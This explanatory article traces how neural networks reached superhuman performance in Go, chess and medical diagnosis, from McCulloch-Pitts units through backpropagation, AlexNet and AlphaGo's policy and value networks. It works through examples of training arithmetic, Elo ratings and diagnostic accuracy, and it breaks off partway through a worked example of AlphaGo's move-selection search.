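# Superhuman neural networks in board games and medical diagnosis, and why performance outran understanding

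## What do "superhuman" and "understanding" mean here?

In March 2016 *AlphaGo*, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators, as Schut, Tomašev and colleagues recall in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). AlphaGo's designers could not say what the program had learned that led to the move.

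AlphaGo chose its moves with the help of neural networks, which are programs made of layers of simple units joined by adjustable numbers. Those numbers come from training on examples or experience, not from a programmer. Since about 2012, such programs have passed the best human players at Go, chess and other games, and matched or beaten doctors on many diagnostic tests. Their builders can measure how well the programs perform, but cannot say in detail what they have learned, or why the training works as well as it does.

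### Units, weights and training

A unit is a small piece of arithmetic. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number, the weight of that input, then adds up the products together with a constant, the bias. Finally it passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. Boston University's *Neural Networks I*, a set of course notes, gives the formula, which for two inputs is

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

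Suppose a single unit estimates the chance that a spot on the skin is cancer from two scores, one for the spot's size and one for how uneven its colour is. One spot scores 2 for size and 1 for colour. The weights start at the arbitrary values 1 and −1, and the bias stays at 0 for simplicity. The weighted sum is then 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1. A common activation function, the sigmoid, turns any sum z into 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which always lies between 0 and 1. A sum of 1 becomes 0.73, or an estimated 73% chance of cancer. But a biopsy has found the spot harmless, so the correct output is 0.

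Training needs a number for how wrong this is, which researchers call the loss. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, define the squared loss as the square of the difference between the right answer and the output, here (0 − 0.73)² = 0.53. The next step is to work out how fast the loss would change if each weight rose a little. For a given weight, that slope is the product of twice the error (2 × 0.73), the steepness of the sigmoid at this point (0.73 × 0.27, or 0.197) and the input that the weight multiplies. It comes to 0.575 for the size weight and 0.287 for the colour weight. The list of slopes for all the weights is the gradient, and gradient descent moves every weight a little way against its slope:

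new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

With a learning rate of 1, the weights become 0.425 and −1.287. The output for the same spot falls from 0.73 to 0.39, and the loss falls from 0.53 to 0.15. Training repeats this step over many examples, usually averaging the slopes over a small batch at a time.

A layer is a row of units that all receive the same inputs, each with its own weights, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Deep learning means training networks with many layers. Without activation functions, any stack of layers would reduce to one weighted sum. *Neural Networks and Backpropagation*, a Stanford lecture by Fei-Fei, Adeli and colleagues (2025), uses a small network that takes in 3,072 numbers (enough for a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels), feeds them to 100 units and feeds the results to 10 more. It has 308,200 weights. The backpropagation algorithm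 computes all the slopes in one pass. Designers can write the full code for training a two-layer network in about 20 lines, and running that code sets the weights.

As Stein and Raidl point out, the slope for any weight depends on the current values of the others, so each correction changes the corrections that follow. After training, researchers try the network on a test set of examples kept out of training. Good performance on new cases is called generalisation. If the network does badly, the researchers change settings such as the learning rate or the number of layers and train it again. Games need no labelled examples because a program can learn through self-play, where it plays against copies of itself and uses the result of the game in place of the right answer.

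### What counts as superhuman

Calling a program "superhuman" means little without naming the task, the measure of success and the people in the comparison. In the strict sense, the program must do better than the best available human experts on that task by that measure, as a pocket calculator does at long division. Many published claims don't meet this standard.

Two-player games are the easy case, because a program can simply beat the champion, as Xu, Walder and Xu note in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021). They also have a good measure. The Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess, is a scale on which the difference between two players predicts the score between them. If one player leads by D points, that player's expected score per game is

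E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For a lead of 200 points the exponent is −0.5, 10^(−0.5) is 0.316, and E is 1/1.316, or about 76%. The official table of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), has the same figure for leads of 198 to 206 points. A score of 76% can mean 76 wins and 24 losses in 100 games, or 52 wins and 48 draws; the formula does not separate the two. After each game a player's rating moves in proportion to the difference between the actual and the expected score, so beating a much weaker player earns almost nothing.

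Chess programs have ratings above 3600, according to University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), whereas only 13 people had ever passed 2800. A lead of 800 points predicts a score of 99%, which leaves the human with about two draws in 100 games. That figure is rough because a rating holds only within the pool of players whose games produced it, and the programs now earn theirs mostly against each other. Still, nobody doubts that the programs are stronger. An Elo rating is calculated only from game results, so it doesn't show how a player chooses moves.

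Comparing programs with humans is harder outside games. Xu and colleagues observe that researchers often treat human labels as the truth, which assumes that the humans are better. If three doctors' labels for a set of X-rays are used as the right answers, a program that finds a tumour all three missed is marked wrong. Xu and colleagues developed a way to estimate performance against true answers that nobody has observed, and concluded that, under their assumptions, several language programs of the time were very probably superhuman.

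Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined who the humans in such comparisons were. On SuperGLUE, then a popular benchmark (a shared set of tasks with a fixed score) for understanding English, the human entry ranked eighth. On one of the ten tasks, the humans had answered only 100 questions, about 3% of the set that the programs answered. On another, they earned an average of $3.60 an hour. On a third, which asked for a choice between two answers, the human error rate was 18.2%, and nobody had reported what the annotators earned. The programs' scores are therefore evidence that they beat a sample of annotators, some of them badly paid, rather than an expert such as Garry Kasparov, whom IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had to beat.

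Whether a program counts as superhuman also depends on the range of cases it can handle. *A neural network walks into a lab* (2020) accepts that networks have achieved superhuman results in Go and breast cancer detection, but argues that a superhuman program should also do well on cases that people would consider similar to those in training. Networks often fail to do this, so beating people on a fixed test set is not enough to show that a network is superhuman.

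### Measuring a diagnosis

A medical test can be wrong in two ways, so a single percentage of correct answers can mislead. Sensitivity is the share of sick people whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears. Suppose a program with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is used on two groups of 1,000 patients. In one group, half the patients are sick, a mix that a researcher might assemble for a study. In the other, only 10 are sick, which is closer to the mix when a clinic screens people who feel well.

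| | 500 sick in 1,000 | 10 sick in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sick and flagged | 450 | 9 |
| Sick and missed | 50 | 1 |
| Healthy but flagged | 50 | 99 |
| Healthy and cleared | 450 | 891 |
| Share of flagged patients who are sick | 90% | 8% |

The program is the same in both columns. Nine out of ten alarms are right where the disease is common, but 99 of the 108 alarms are false where it is rare, because even a small error rate among 990 healthy people produces more false alarms than there are sick people. A program that declared everyone healthy would be right about 99% of the second group but would find no disease.

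Most diagnostic networks produce a score between 0 and 1, as the unit with two inputs did, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the network flags a person as sick. A lower threshold flags more sick people, but also more healthy ones. The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic", a name from radar) plots sensitivity against the share of healthy people flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect.

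The AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. In the group with 10 sick patients there are 10 × 990 = 9,900 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.95 means that the sick patient scores higher in 9,405 of them (ties count as half). Because it compares patients in these pairs, the AUC does not depend on how common the disease is. That makes it convenient for comparing programs, but a program with a high AUC can still produce the 99 false alarms in the table. A doctor who answers only yes or no appears on the graph as a single point. When a program's curve passes above that point, the program can match the doctor's sensitivity with fewer false alarms. Many claims of superhuman diagnosis rest on this comparison.

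### Four kinds of understanding

None of these measures requires anyone to know how a program reaches its answers. The claim that nobody understands neural networks is true in some senses of "understand" and false in others.

One gap in understanding is why training works at all. *Understanding Deep Learning* (Endemann, 2024) reproduces a note in which Simon Prince calls the title of his 2023 textbook of the same name partly a joke, because "no-one really understands deep learning at the time of writing". Modern networks can have more weights than training examples. Such networks often do well on new examples, though one would expect them to memorise the training examples and do badly on others. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, agree that no unified account exists yet but see one emerging. They stress that nothing about the process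 is hidden, since researchers can record every weight at every step; the obstacle is its complexity. Stein and Raidl are less hopeful and think that some of the difficulty may be irreducible. The two positions are partly compatible, because Simon and colleagues mainly want to predict averages, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules, while Stein and Raidl also consider the paths of individual weights.

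Knowing what computation a trained network performs is a separate matter. This is easy for the unit with two inputs. After its one step of training, its weight for uneven colour is −1.287, so it treats uneven colour as a sign of health. A dermatologist would see at once that this is medically the wrong way round. Nobody can do this by eye for a network with 308,200 weights. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) says that the mathematics of a network is fully explicit, yet in general nobody can state which algorithm it carries out. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) adds that people can inspect the weights but cannot survey them.

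A doctor or a patient is more likely to ask why the program gave one particular answer. MIT CSAIL's *How to tell if artificial intelligence is working the way we want* distinguishes local explanations, which deal with a single prediction, from global ones, which describe the whole model. A local method may highlight the pixels that counted most in an X-ray, or find a change to the input that would reverse the answer. Yilun Zhou, a researcher at CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, warns that checking an explanation is circular, because it would mean comparing the explanation with what the network really does, which nobody knows. AlphaGo's designers were in a similar position. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* quotes one of them as saying of the program that "we have no idea what moves it will come up with".

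Understanding can also mean knowing where a network will fail, for example on which patients, with which scanner, or against which style of play. This knowledge can come from testing alone. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes a view that people can show a black box is reliable without understanding its inner workings. The weak point of that view is that tests cover only the conditions somebody thought to try. The same paper describes how philosophers have divided the subject. Boge separates how a network learns from what it learns, and Søgaard separates why a network gives an output from why its weights have the values they do. Neither distinction covers where a network will fail, which is what a hospital most needs to know.

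A designer can have any of these without the others. MIT CSAIL describes a network that correctly classifies a skin lesion as cancerous, but only because of an unrelated mark that often appears in photographs of cancer. Suppose a highlighting method reveals the mark in one photograph. The designer now knows why the network gave that answer, but not what it does with the thousands of photographs that have no mark. Suppose she then tests it on 1,000 unmarked photographs, and its sensitivity drops from 90% to 55%. She now knows one situation in which it fails, but she still cannot write down the computation or explain why training made the network rely so much on the mark when it could have learned from the lesion.

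Her position is reversed with the two-input unit. She can follow every step of its training, read both weights and explain any answer it gives. The unit will still make mistakes if a clinic buys a camera that makes every spot look larger, and she could not discover this by studying the weights.

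## How did neural networks grow from a 1943 model to the systems of the 2010s?

Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a self-taught logician, described the first artificial neuron in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943). Their unit is either on or off. It counts its active inputs and turns on if the count reaches a threshold, unless an inhibitory input is active. With two inputs, a threshold of 2 gives "A and B", and a threshold of 1 gives "A or B". McCulloch and Pitts showed that networks of such units can compute any statement of propositional logic, which suggested that a brain might work as a logical machine. The units could not learn, so a designer had to choose every connection by hand and therefore knew what the network computed.

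The Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949) that when one nerve cell repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger. Later researchers turned this into a formula in which a connection's weight grows in proportion to the product of the two cells' activity. Neural networks have stored what they learn in the strength of their connections ever since. But Hebb's rule has no term for error, so it strengthens connections between cells that are active together whether or not the result is right.

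### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, designed a network that learned from its errors. He published the design, called the perceptron, in 1958 and built a machine version, the Mark I, which received images of simple shapes through 400 photocells. Fixed, partly random wiring connected the photocells to 512 intermediate units. Learning changed only the weights between those units and the eight output units, using electric motors to turn the dials that stored the weights.

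A perceptron's output is 1 if the weighted sum plus the bias is above zero, and 0 otherwise. After each example, the rule is

new weight = old weight + learning rate × (right answer − output) × input

and the bias changes in the same way, as if its input were always 1. Suppose a perceptron with two inputs has to learn "A or B". It starts with weights −1 and 1 and a bias of 0, and the learning rate is 1. The first example has A on and B off, so the right answer is 1. The sum is −1, the output is 0 and the error is 1. The weight for A therefore rises from −1 to 0 and the bias from 0 to 1, while the weight for B stays the same because its input was 0. The sum for this example is now 1, and the output is right. But the new bias makes the perceptron answer 1 when both inputs are off. Three more corrections lead to weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of 0, which give the right answer in all four cases.

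Around 1960, Rosenblatt and others proved that the perceptron learning rule will find weights that get every training example right after a finite number of corrections, if such weights exist. Designers of today's deep networks have no equally general guarantee that training will succeed.

The catch is the "if". In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT examined which tasks have such a set of weights. The best-known one that does not is "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. A single unit would have to satisfy four conditions:

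| Input A | Input B | Right answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | b ≤ 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ + b > 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ + b > 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 |

Adding the two conditions for the answer 1 gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding the two for the answer 0 gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These cannot both be true, so no values of w₁, w₂ and b satisfy all four conditions.

Minsky and Papert's theorems covered larger perceptrons, with a layer of fixed intermediate units like the Mark I's. They proved that a perceptron can tell whether the number of black points in a picture is odd only if at least one intermediate unit receives every point. XOR is this problem with two points. They also proved that a perceptron whose intermediate units each receive only a limited part of the picture cannot tell, for pictures of every size, whether a figure is in one piece.

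A network with a hidden layer, meaning units between the inputs and the output, can solve XOR. One hidden unit computes "A or B", another computes "A and B", and the output unit turns on when the "or" unit is on and the "and" unit is off. Researchers knew this in 1969, but they lacked a way to train the hidden units. Rosenblatt's rule needs a right answer for every unit it corrects, and the training examples give right answers only for the output. Minsky and Papert wrote that extending perceptrons to many layers would probably be "sterile", though they called this an intuitive judgement that others should test.

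### Did one book kill the field?

*AI and Play, Part 2* (Hsu, 2020), a history for the Computer History Museum, repeats the common story that most neural network research stopped after the book. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved, reports in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) that researchers at the time disagreed about what the proofs meant. The interpretation that prevailed was that neural networks could make no further progress. Olazaran attributes its success to the rise of symbolic AI, the rival approach based on explicit symbols and rules, whose supporters needed to justify the funding and authorities it was acquiring. When neural network research revived in the late 1980s, the accepted history changed again.

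The timing also counts against the story. *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (Olazaran, 1993) describes separately how the dispute ended for three American groups. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford could not find a good way to train several layers and had turned to filters for electronic signals by the mid-1960s. A group at the Stanford Research Institute began work in 1966 on Shakey, a robot that planned its actions with symbolic logic. Only Rosenblatt was still closely identified with perceptrons in 1969, and he died in a boating accident two years later. Papert (1988) mocked the standard history as a "romantic story" in which he had been assigned a role, although he was not a neutral witness.

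Still, the field did slump in the 1970s. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks notable machine-learning systems, lists ten from the 1960s, two from the 1970s and twenty from the 1980s. The list is incomplete and includes some systems that were not neural networks, but the drop is too large to dismiss. The book probably sped up a decline that had begun because nobody could train more than one layer.

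### Backpropagation and the digit readers

The solution was the backpropagation algorithm, which several people developed independently. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, published the general method in 1970 as a way to track rounding errors in long calculations. Paul Werbos developed a version in his 1974 Harvard thesis and later applied it to neural networks. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous with *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors* (1986).

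The first change was to replace the perceptron's on-off step with a smooth curve such as the sigmoid, so that a small change in a weight makes a small change in the output. The chain rule of calculus then gives the slope for any weight, however deep in the network. It says that the effect of one quantity on another through a series of steps is the product of the effects at each step. Take the smallest possible two-layer network. An input x passes through a weight w to a hidden unit with output h, which passes through a weight v to an output unit with output y. The right answer is t, the loss is (t − y)² and there are no biases. The slopes are

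slope for v = 2(y − t) × y(1 − y) × h

slope for w = 2(y − t) × y(1 − y) × v × h(1 − h) × x

The factors y(1 − y) and h(1 − h) are the steepness of the sigmoid at each unit. For example, let x be 2, w be 0, v be 2 and t be 0. Then h is 0.5 and y is 0.73. The part common to both lines, 2(y − t) × y(1 − y), is 0.287. The slope for v is 0.287 × 0.5 = 0.144, and the slope for w is 0.287 × 2 × 0.25 × 2 = 0.287. With a learning rate of 1, one step changes v to 1.856 and w to −0.287, and the output falls from 0.73 to 0.66.

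Backpropagation can train hidden units without anyone specifying their correct outputs. It works backwards from the output, computing each shared product once and reusing it for the layer before. Where a unit feeds several others, the algorithm adds up the contributions from all of them. Nudging each weight in turn and rerunning the network would instead take one extra run per weight, or 308,200 per example for the network in the Stanford lecture.

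Rumelhart and his co-authors also showed that hidden units could develop useful features that no one had programmed. They trained a small network on 100 of the 104 facts about relationships in two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian. The network received only names and relationships. After training, one hidden unit separated the English people from the Italians, while others represented a person's generation or branch of the family. The researchers could see this by drawing the weights, because the layer had only six units.

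Networks needed a further idea to handle images, which Kunihiko Fukushima, at the laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, had published in 1980. He based his network, the neocognitron, on findings about the visual cortex of cats. One kind of cell detects a small feature, such as a diagonal stroke, at one place in the picture, and many copies with the same weights detect it everywhere else. A second kind of cell responds if any of these detectors in its neighbourhood is active, so a digit that moves slightly still gives the same result. Fukushima stacked several pairs of layers, with one kind of cell in each layer of a pair. He trained them without labels by strengthening the cells that responded most to each pattern, much as Hebb had proposed.

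In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories used backpropagation to train a network with shared weights, a design now called a convolutional network. Their network read handwritten digits from postcodes on US mail. It had 64,660 connections, but many of them shared weights, so it had only 9,760 separate weights to learn. After training on 7,291 digits, it misread about 5% of 2,007 new ones. LeNet-5, a 1998 successor with about 60,000 weights, misread less than 1% of the digits in a larger test, and banks used networks of this family to read millions of cheques.

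### The years of the support vector machine

Although neural networks were reading cheques and had isolated successes such as the backgammon program TD-Gammon in 1992, most researchers in machine learning preferred other methods from the mid-1990s to about 2010. Their favourite was the support vector machine, which Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik, also at Bell Laboratories, presented in its standard form in 1995. It separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Finding that boundary is a convex problem, so the loss is shaped like a bowl, and any method that keeps going downhill reaches the bottom. Vapnik's theory also gave limits on the expected error for new cases. In 2002 a support vector machine misread 0.56% of the digits in the standard test, against 0.8% for the best version of LeNet-5.

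A neural network's loss has no such simple shape. Yoshua Bengio, one of the few who kept working on deep networks, recalls in Scientific American's *Springtime for AI* (2016) that many researchers believed gradient descent would get stuck in a local minimum, a dip from which every small step leads uphill even though much lower ground lies elsewhere. Papers on neural networks were hard to publish, and graduate students were reluctant to take up the subject. Attempts to train networks with more than two or three layers had often failed.

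One reason is that the chain rule multiplies together a steepness factor, h(1 − h), for each layer, and this factor is never more than 0.25. Ten of them multiply to less than one millionth, so the earliest layers hardly learn unless large weights compensate. In 2006 Hinton, Bengio and others worked around this by training one layer at a time. By 2011 they had a simpler remedy, a unit that outputs its sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope is 1 whenever it is active, so the product does not shrink in the same way.

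The worry about local minima was largely mistaken, because in a large enough network most local minima are almost as good as the best solution. But Bengio wrote in 2016 that researchers had established this only within the past year, well after deep networks had started to win. The field had chosen a method in the 1990s whose training it could explain, and then moved to deep networks before anyone could explain why their training worked.

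### Why 2012 was the turning point

ImageNet is a collection of millions of labelled photographs that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues began publishing in 2009. They took the pictures from the internet and paid online workers to check the labels. A yearly contest used 1.2 million of them for training, in 1,000 categories that included more than 100 breeds of dog. A program could give five guesses for each test photograph, and its error was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. The winning program's error was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011.

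In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a convolutional network now known as AlexNet in the ImageNet contest. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used features designed by people. The 15.3% came from averaging seven networks, two of which had trained on extra ImageNet pictures. Averaging five networks without the extra pictures gave 16.4%, and a single network gave about 18%, still far below the runner-up's error rate.

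Little in AlexNet's basic design was new. It combined LeCun's convolutional layers, backpropagation and the 2011 type of unit with a recent technique called dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network does not depend too much on any one of them. AlexNet differed from LeNet-5 mainly in scale. It had 60 million weights, a thousand times as many, and 20 times as many training images. By Epoch AI's estimates, its training took about 170,000 times as much computation.

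Graphics processors made that practical. Manufacturers had developed them for video games, which, like neural networks, need the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Bengio estimates that they were about ten times faster. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet in five or six days on two gaming cards. But computing power alone was not enough. Epoch AI estimates that a Google network from the same summer, which learned mainly from unlabelled video frames, used slightly more computation than AlexNet, but it had no comparable effect on the field. AlexNet also had the large labelled dataset and a public contest whose result rivals could not dispute.

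### How image recognition "passed" people

The usual estimate of human error on this task is 5.1%, a third of AlexNet's, so Hsu is wrong to write that AlexNet was more reliable than humans. But neural networks had already beaten people on a narrower task. In a 2011 contest on German traffic signs, a committee of convolutional networks from the Swiss laboratory IDSIA classified 99.46% of 12,630 pictures correctly, compared with 99.22% for the best person and 98.84% for the average person. The committee made about 68 mistakes, and the best person made about 99. The organisers had already cut each sign out of its scene, and every picture belonged to one of 43 types, so a program never had to find a sign or decide that there was none.

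The 5.1% figure comes from Olga Russakovsky and colleagues, who described the ImageNet contest in 2015. It is the error rate of one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a graduate student at Stanford. He practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500 test pictures, choosing from all 1,000 categories. A second annotator, who practised on 100 pictures and labelled 258, got 12.0% wrong. Over a third of Karpathy's errors involved fine distinctions, such as between breeds of dog, and in another quarter he hadn't noticed that the right category was on the list.

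In February 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft Research reported an error of 4.94%, in a paper with "Surpassing Human-Level Performance" in its title. This was 0.16 percentage points lower than Karpathy's 5.1%. But his figure came from only 1,500 pictures, so chance alone makes it uncertain by about 1.1 points either way, and the result did not show that the network was better than Karpathy. The researchers themselves warned that it did not mean machines saw better than people in general.

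Two later studies repeated the comparison more carefully. Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. Networks' accuracy on their first guess fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The networks' ranking hardly changed, and Recht and colleagues suspected that accuracy fell because the new pictures were slightly harder rather than because researchers had tuned their networks to the old test.

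Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues (2020) then had five trained people take both tests. Experts had first reviewed the pictures and allowed more than one correct label where a picture showed several things. The people did about equally well on the old and new pictures, while every network did worse on the new ones. Only the newest networks, from 2020, matched the best of the five people. On the 590 categories of objects, which exclude animals and other living things, that person was still ahead of the best network by 4 points on the old test and 10 on the new.

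Networks therefore matched a well-prepared person on ImageNet around 2020, about five years after the headlines. They have improved since. In 2022 Vijay Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed the answers that a few leading networks still got marked wrong, and found that nearly half were correct and the label was wrong or incomplete.

### Growth in size and computation

The table gives each system's number of weights, where the developer has published it, and the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Epoch AI estimated the operations, except in the last row, which gives a limit stated by the developer, Anthropic. ResNet-152 is a 152-layer network from He's group that helped win the 2015 ImageNet contest. The systems below it are language models.

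| System | Year | Weights | Operations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron Mark I | 1957 | up to 512 per output | 6.9 × 10⁵ |
| Postcode reader | 1989 | 9,760 | 1.5 × 10¹² |
| LeNet-5 | 1998 | 60,000 | 2.8 × 10¹² |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 60 million | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| ResNet-152 | 2015 | 60 million | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | not published | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
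| Grok 4 | 2025 | not published | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Most Claude models | 2026 | not published | under 10²⁶ |

These numbers are rough estimates, which Epoch AI considers accurate to within a factor of 3 at best and a factor of 30 for the most speculative. The growth far exceeds that uncertainty, since GPT-4 took about 45 million times as much computation to train as AlexNet. According to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), training computation doubled roughly every two years until 2010 and every six months afterwards, while the number of weights doubled about once a year. The two need not grow together. ResNet-152, for example, has about as many weights as AlexNet but took some 20 times the computation to train.

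For a long time the biggest systems were also the most capable, and Our World in Data attributes much of the recent progress to scale. The link between size and capability is less clear in 2026. By mid-year the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of xAI's Grok 4. In December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he disclosed that most of the year's Claude models were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new performance records. Kaplan credits algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get more out of the same computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a study from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, put such gains at about sixfold a year.

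In Kaplan's data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after the first stage of training. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The improvement came from later training by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Similarly, OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the index and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text. Radar Digital notes that the index scores came from different test set-ups, so small gaps mean little.

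## How did a neural network come to beat the best Go players?

AlphaGo combined a learned judgement of positions with a search through possible moves. Two earlier programs had each shown what one of these could achieve. Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, in 1992. Its neural network had a single hidden layer of at most 80 units and estimated each side's chance of winning from a given position. The program tried each legal move and chose the one that led to the position with the best estimate.

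Tesauro trained the network by self-play, using a method called temporal-difference learning. If the network gives a player a 60% chance of winning at one turn and 70% at the next, training adjusts the weights so that the earlier position scores a little higher. At the end of the game, the real result replaces the later estimate. Over many games, information about who won spreads backwards from the final positions to the opening.

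After 300,000 games of self-play, the first version of TD-Gammon lost to leading players by 13 points over 51 games. A later version, after 1.5 million games, lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, calls TD-Gammon superhuman. Tesauro's 1994 paper claimed only "master-level play", which fits these scores better. Similar networks for Go reached only a weak amateur level, even on small boards. Backgammon may have suited self-play because the dice force a program into a wide variety of positions.

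IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, relied on minimax search, which assumes that each player will choose the reply that is worst for the other. When the search stopped, a formula scored the position it had reached. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*. The world champion, Garry Kasparov, beat it in 1996 with three wins, two draws and a loss, but lost the 1997 rematch by 3.5 points to 2.5.

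People had designed that formula. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual form in chess programs as a weighted sum of features such as material, pawn structure and the safety of the king. In a toy version, a knight counts 3, a pawn 1 and an exposed king −0.5. A side that is a knight ahead and two pawns behind, with its king exposed, scores 3 − 2 − 0.5 = 0.5. Deep Blue had about 8,000 features, but each described something on the board. An engineer could take any move, follow the expected line of play to its last position and see which features produced the move's score.

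### Why Go resisted a written formula

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a grid. A group of stones with no empty point next to it is removed from the board, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. There are therefore roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences of moves in Go and 10¹²³ in chess.

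Go is harder for computers than chess partly because its positions are harder to judge. A chess program cannot examine all 10¹²³ sequences in chess either, but it can stop early because a count of the pieces gives a fair idea of who is ahead. In Go all stones are alike, and a stone's value depends on whether its group will survive, which may depend on a fight on the far side of the board 50 moves later. Strong players speak of "light" and "heavy" shapes and of *aji*, the possibilities that remain in a position. These ideas are much harder to turn into code than the rules are, according to Scientific American.

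In 2006 researchers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which does without a formula. From a given position, it plays many fast, partly random games to the end, called rollouts, and counts how often each side wins. It keeps a tree of the moves it has tried and returns more often to those that have done well. The search deliberately skips some moves. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that this seemed strange to researchers brought up on minimax, who made sure to try every move because a harmless-looking one might hide a deep attack. Monte Carlo search nevertheless worked much better in Go, though programs then stayed around the level of strong amateurs for years.

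### The networks inside AlphaGo

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added neural networks to guide it. The policy network assigns a probability to every legal move in a position. It has 13 layers and about 3.9 million weights, calculated from the published layer sizes. Silver and colleagues trained it on 28.4 million positions from games between strong players on KGS, a Go website, with the human's move as the right answer. After three weeks on 50 graphics processors, it predicted the human move in 57.0% of unseen positions, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result.

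The researchers gave the network 48 grids of numbers. Besides the positions of the stones, these showed how many empty points each group touched, how many stones a move would capture, and whether a ladder (a chase that can run across the whole board) would work. With only the stones and the recent moves as input, accuracy was 55.7%, so the network had learned most of what it needed without the extra information.

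Predicting human moves is not the same as winning, so the researchers made a copy of the policy network and had it play against earlier versions of itself. If the copy won, training made every move it had chosen in that game slightly more probable, and if it lost, training made them slightly less probable. This also rewards bad moves in a won game, but over 1.28 million games these errors tend to cancel out. Training took one day. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations for each move.

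The value network takes in a position and returns one number between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). The researchers first trained it on whole games played by people. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The researchers then had the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself, and trained the value network on one position from each. It now did almost as well on new positions, with an error of 0.234, as on the training positions, with an error of 0.226.

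### How the search picks a move

Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree. At every position on the way, the program calculates a score for each legal move and follows the move with the highest:

score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is the average result, from −1 to 1, of earlier simulations that went through the move, scored for the player whose turn it is. P is the probability the policy network assigns to the move. N is the number of times the search has tried the move, and "total visits" is the sum of N over all moves in that position. The constant c, which AlphaGo's designers set to 5, controls how much weight untested moves receive.

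Suppose a position has three legal moves and 100 visits so far, so the square root is 10.

| Move | P | N | Q | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 74 | 0.20 | 30/75 = 0.40 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.32 | 19 | −0.25 | 16/20 = 0.80 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.08 | 7 | 0.15 | 4/8 = 0.50 | 0.65 |

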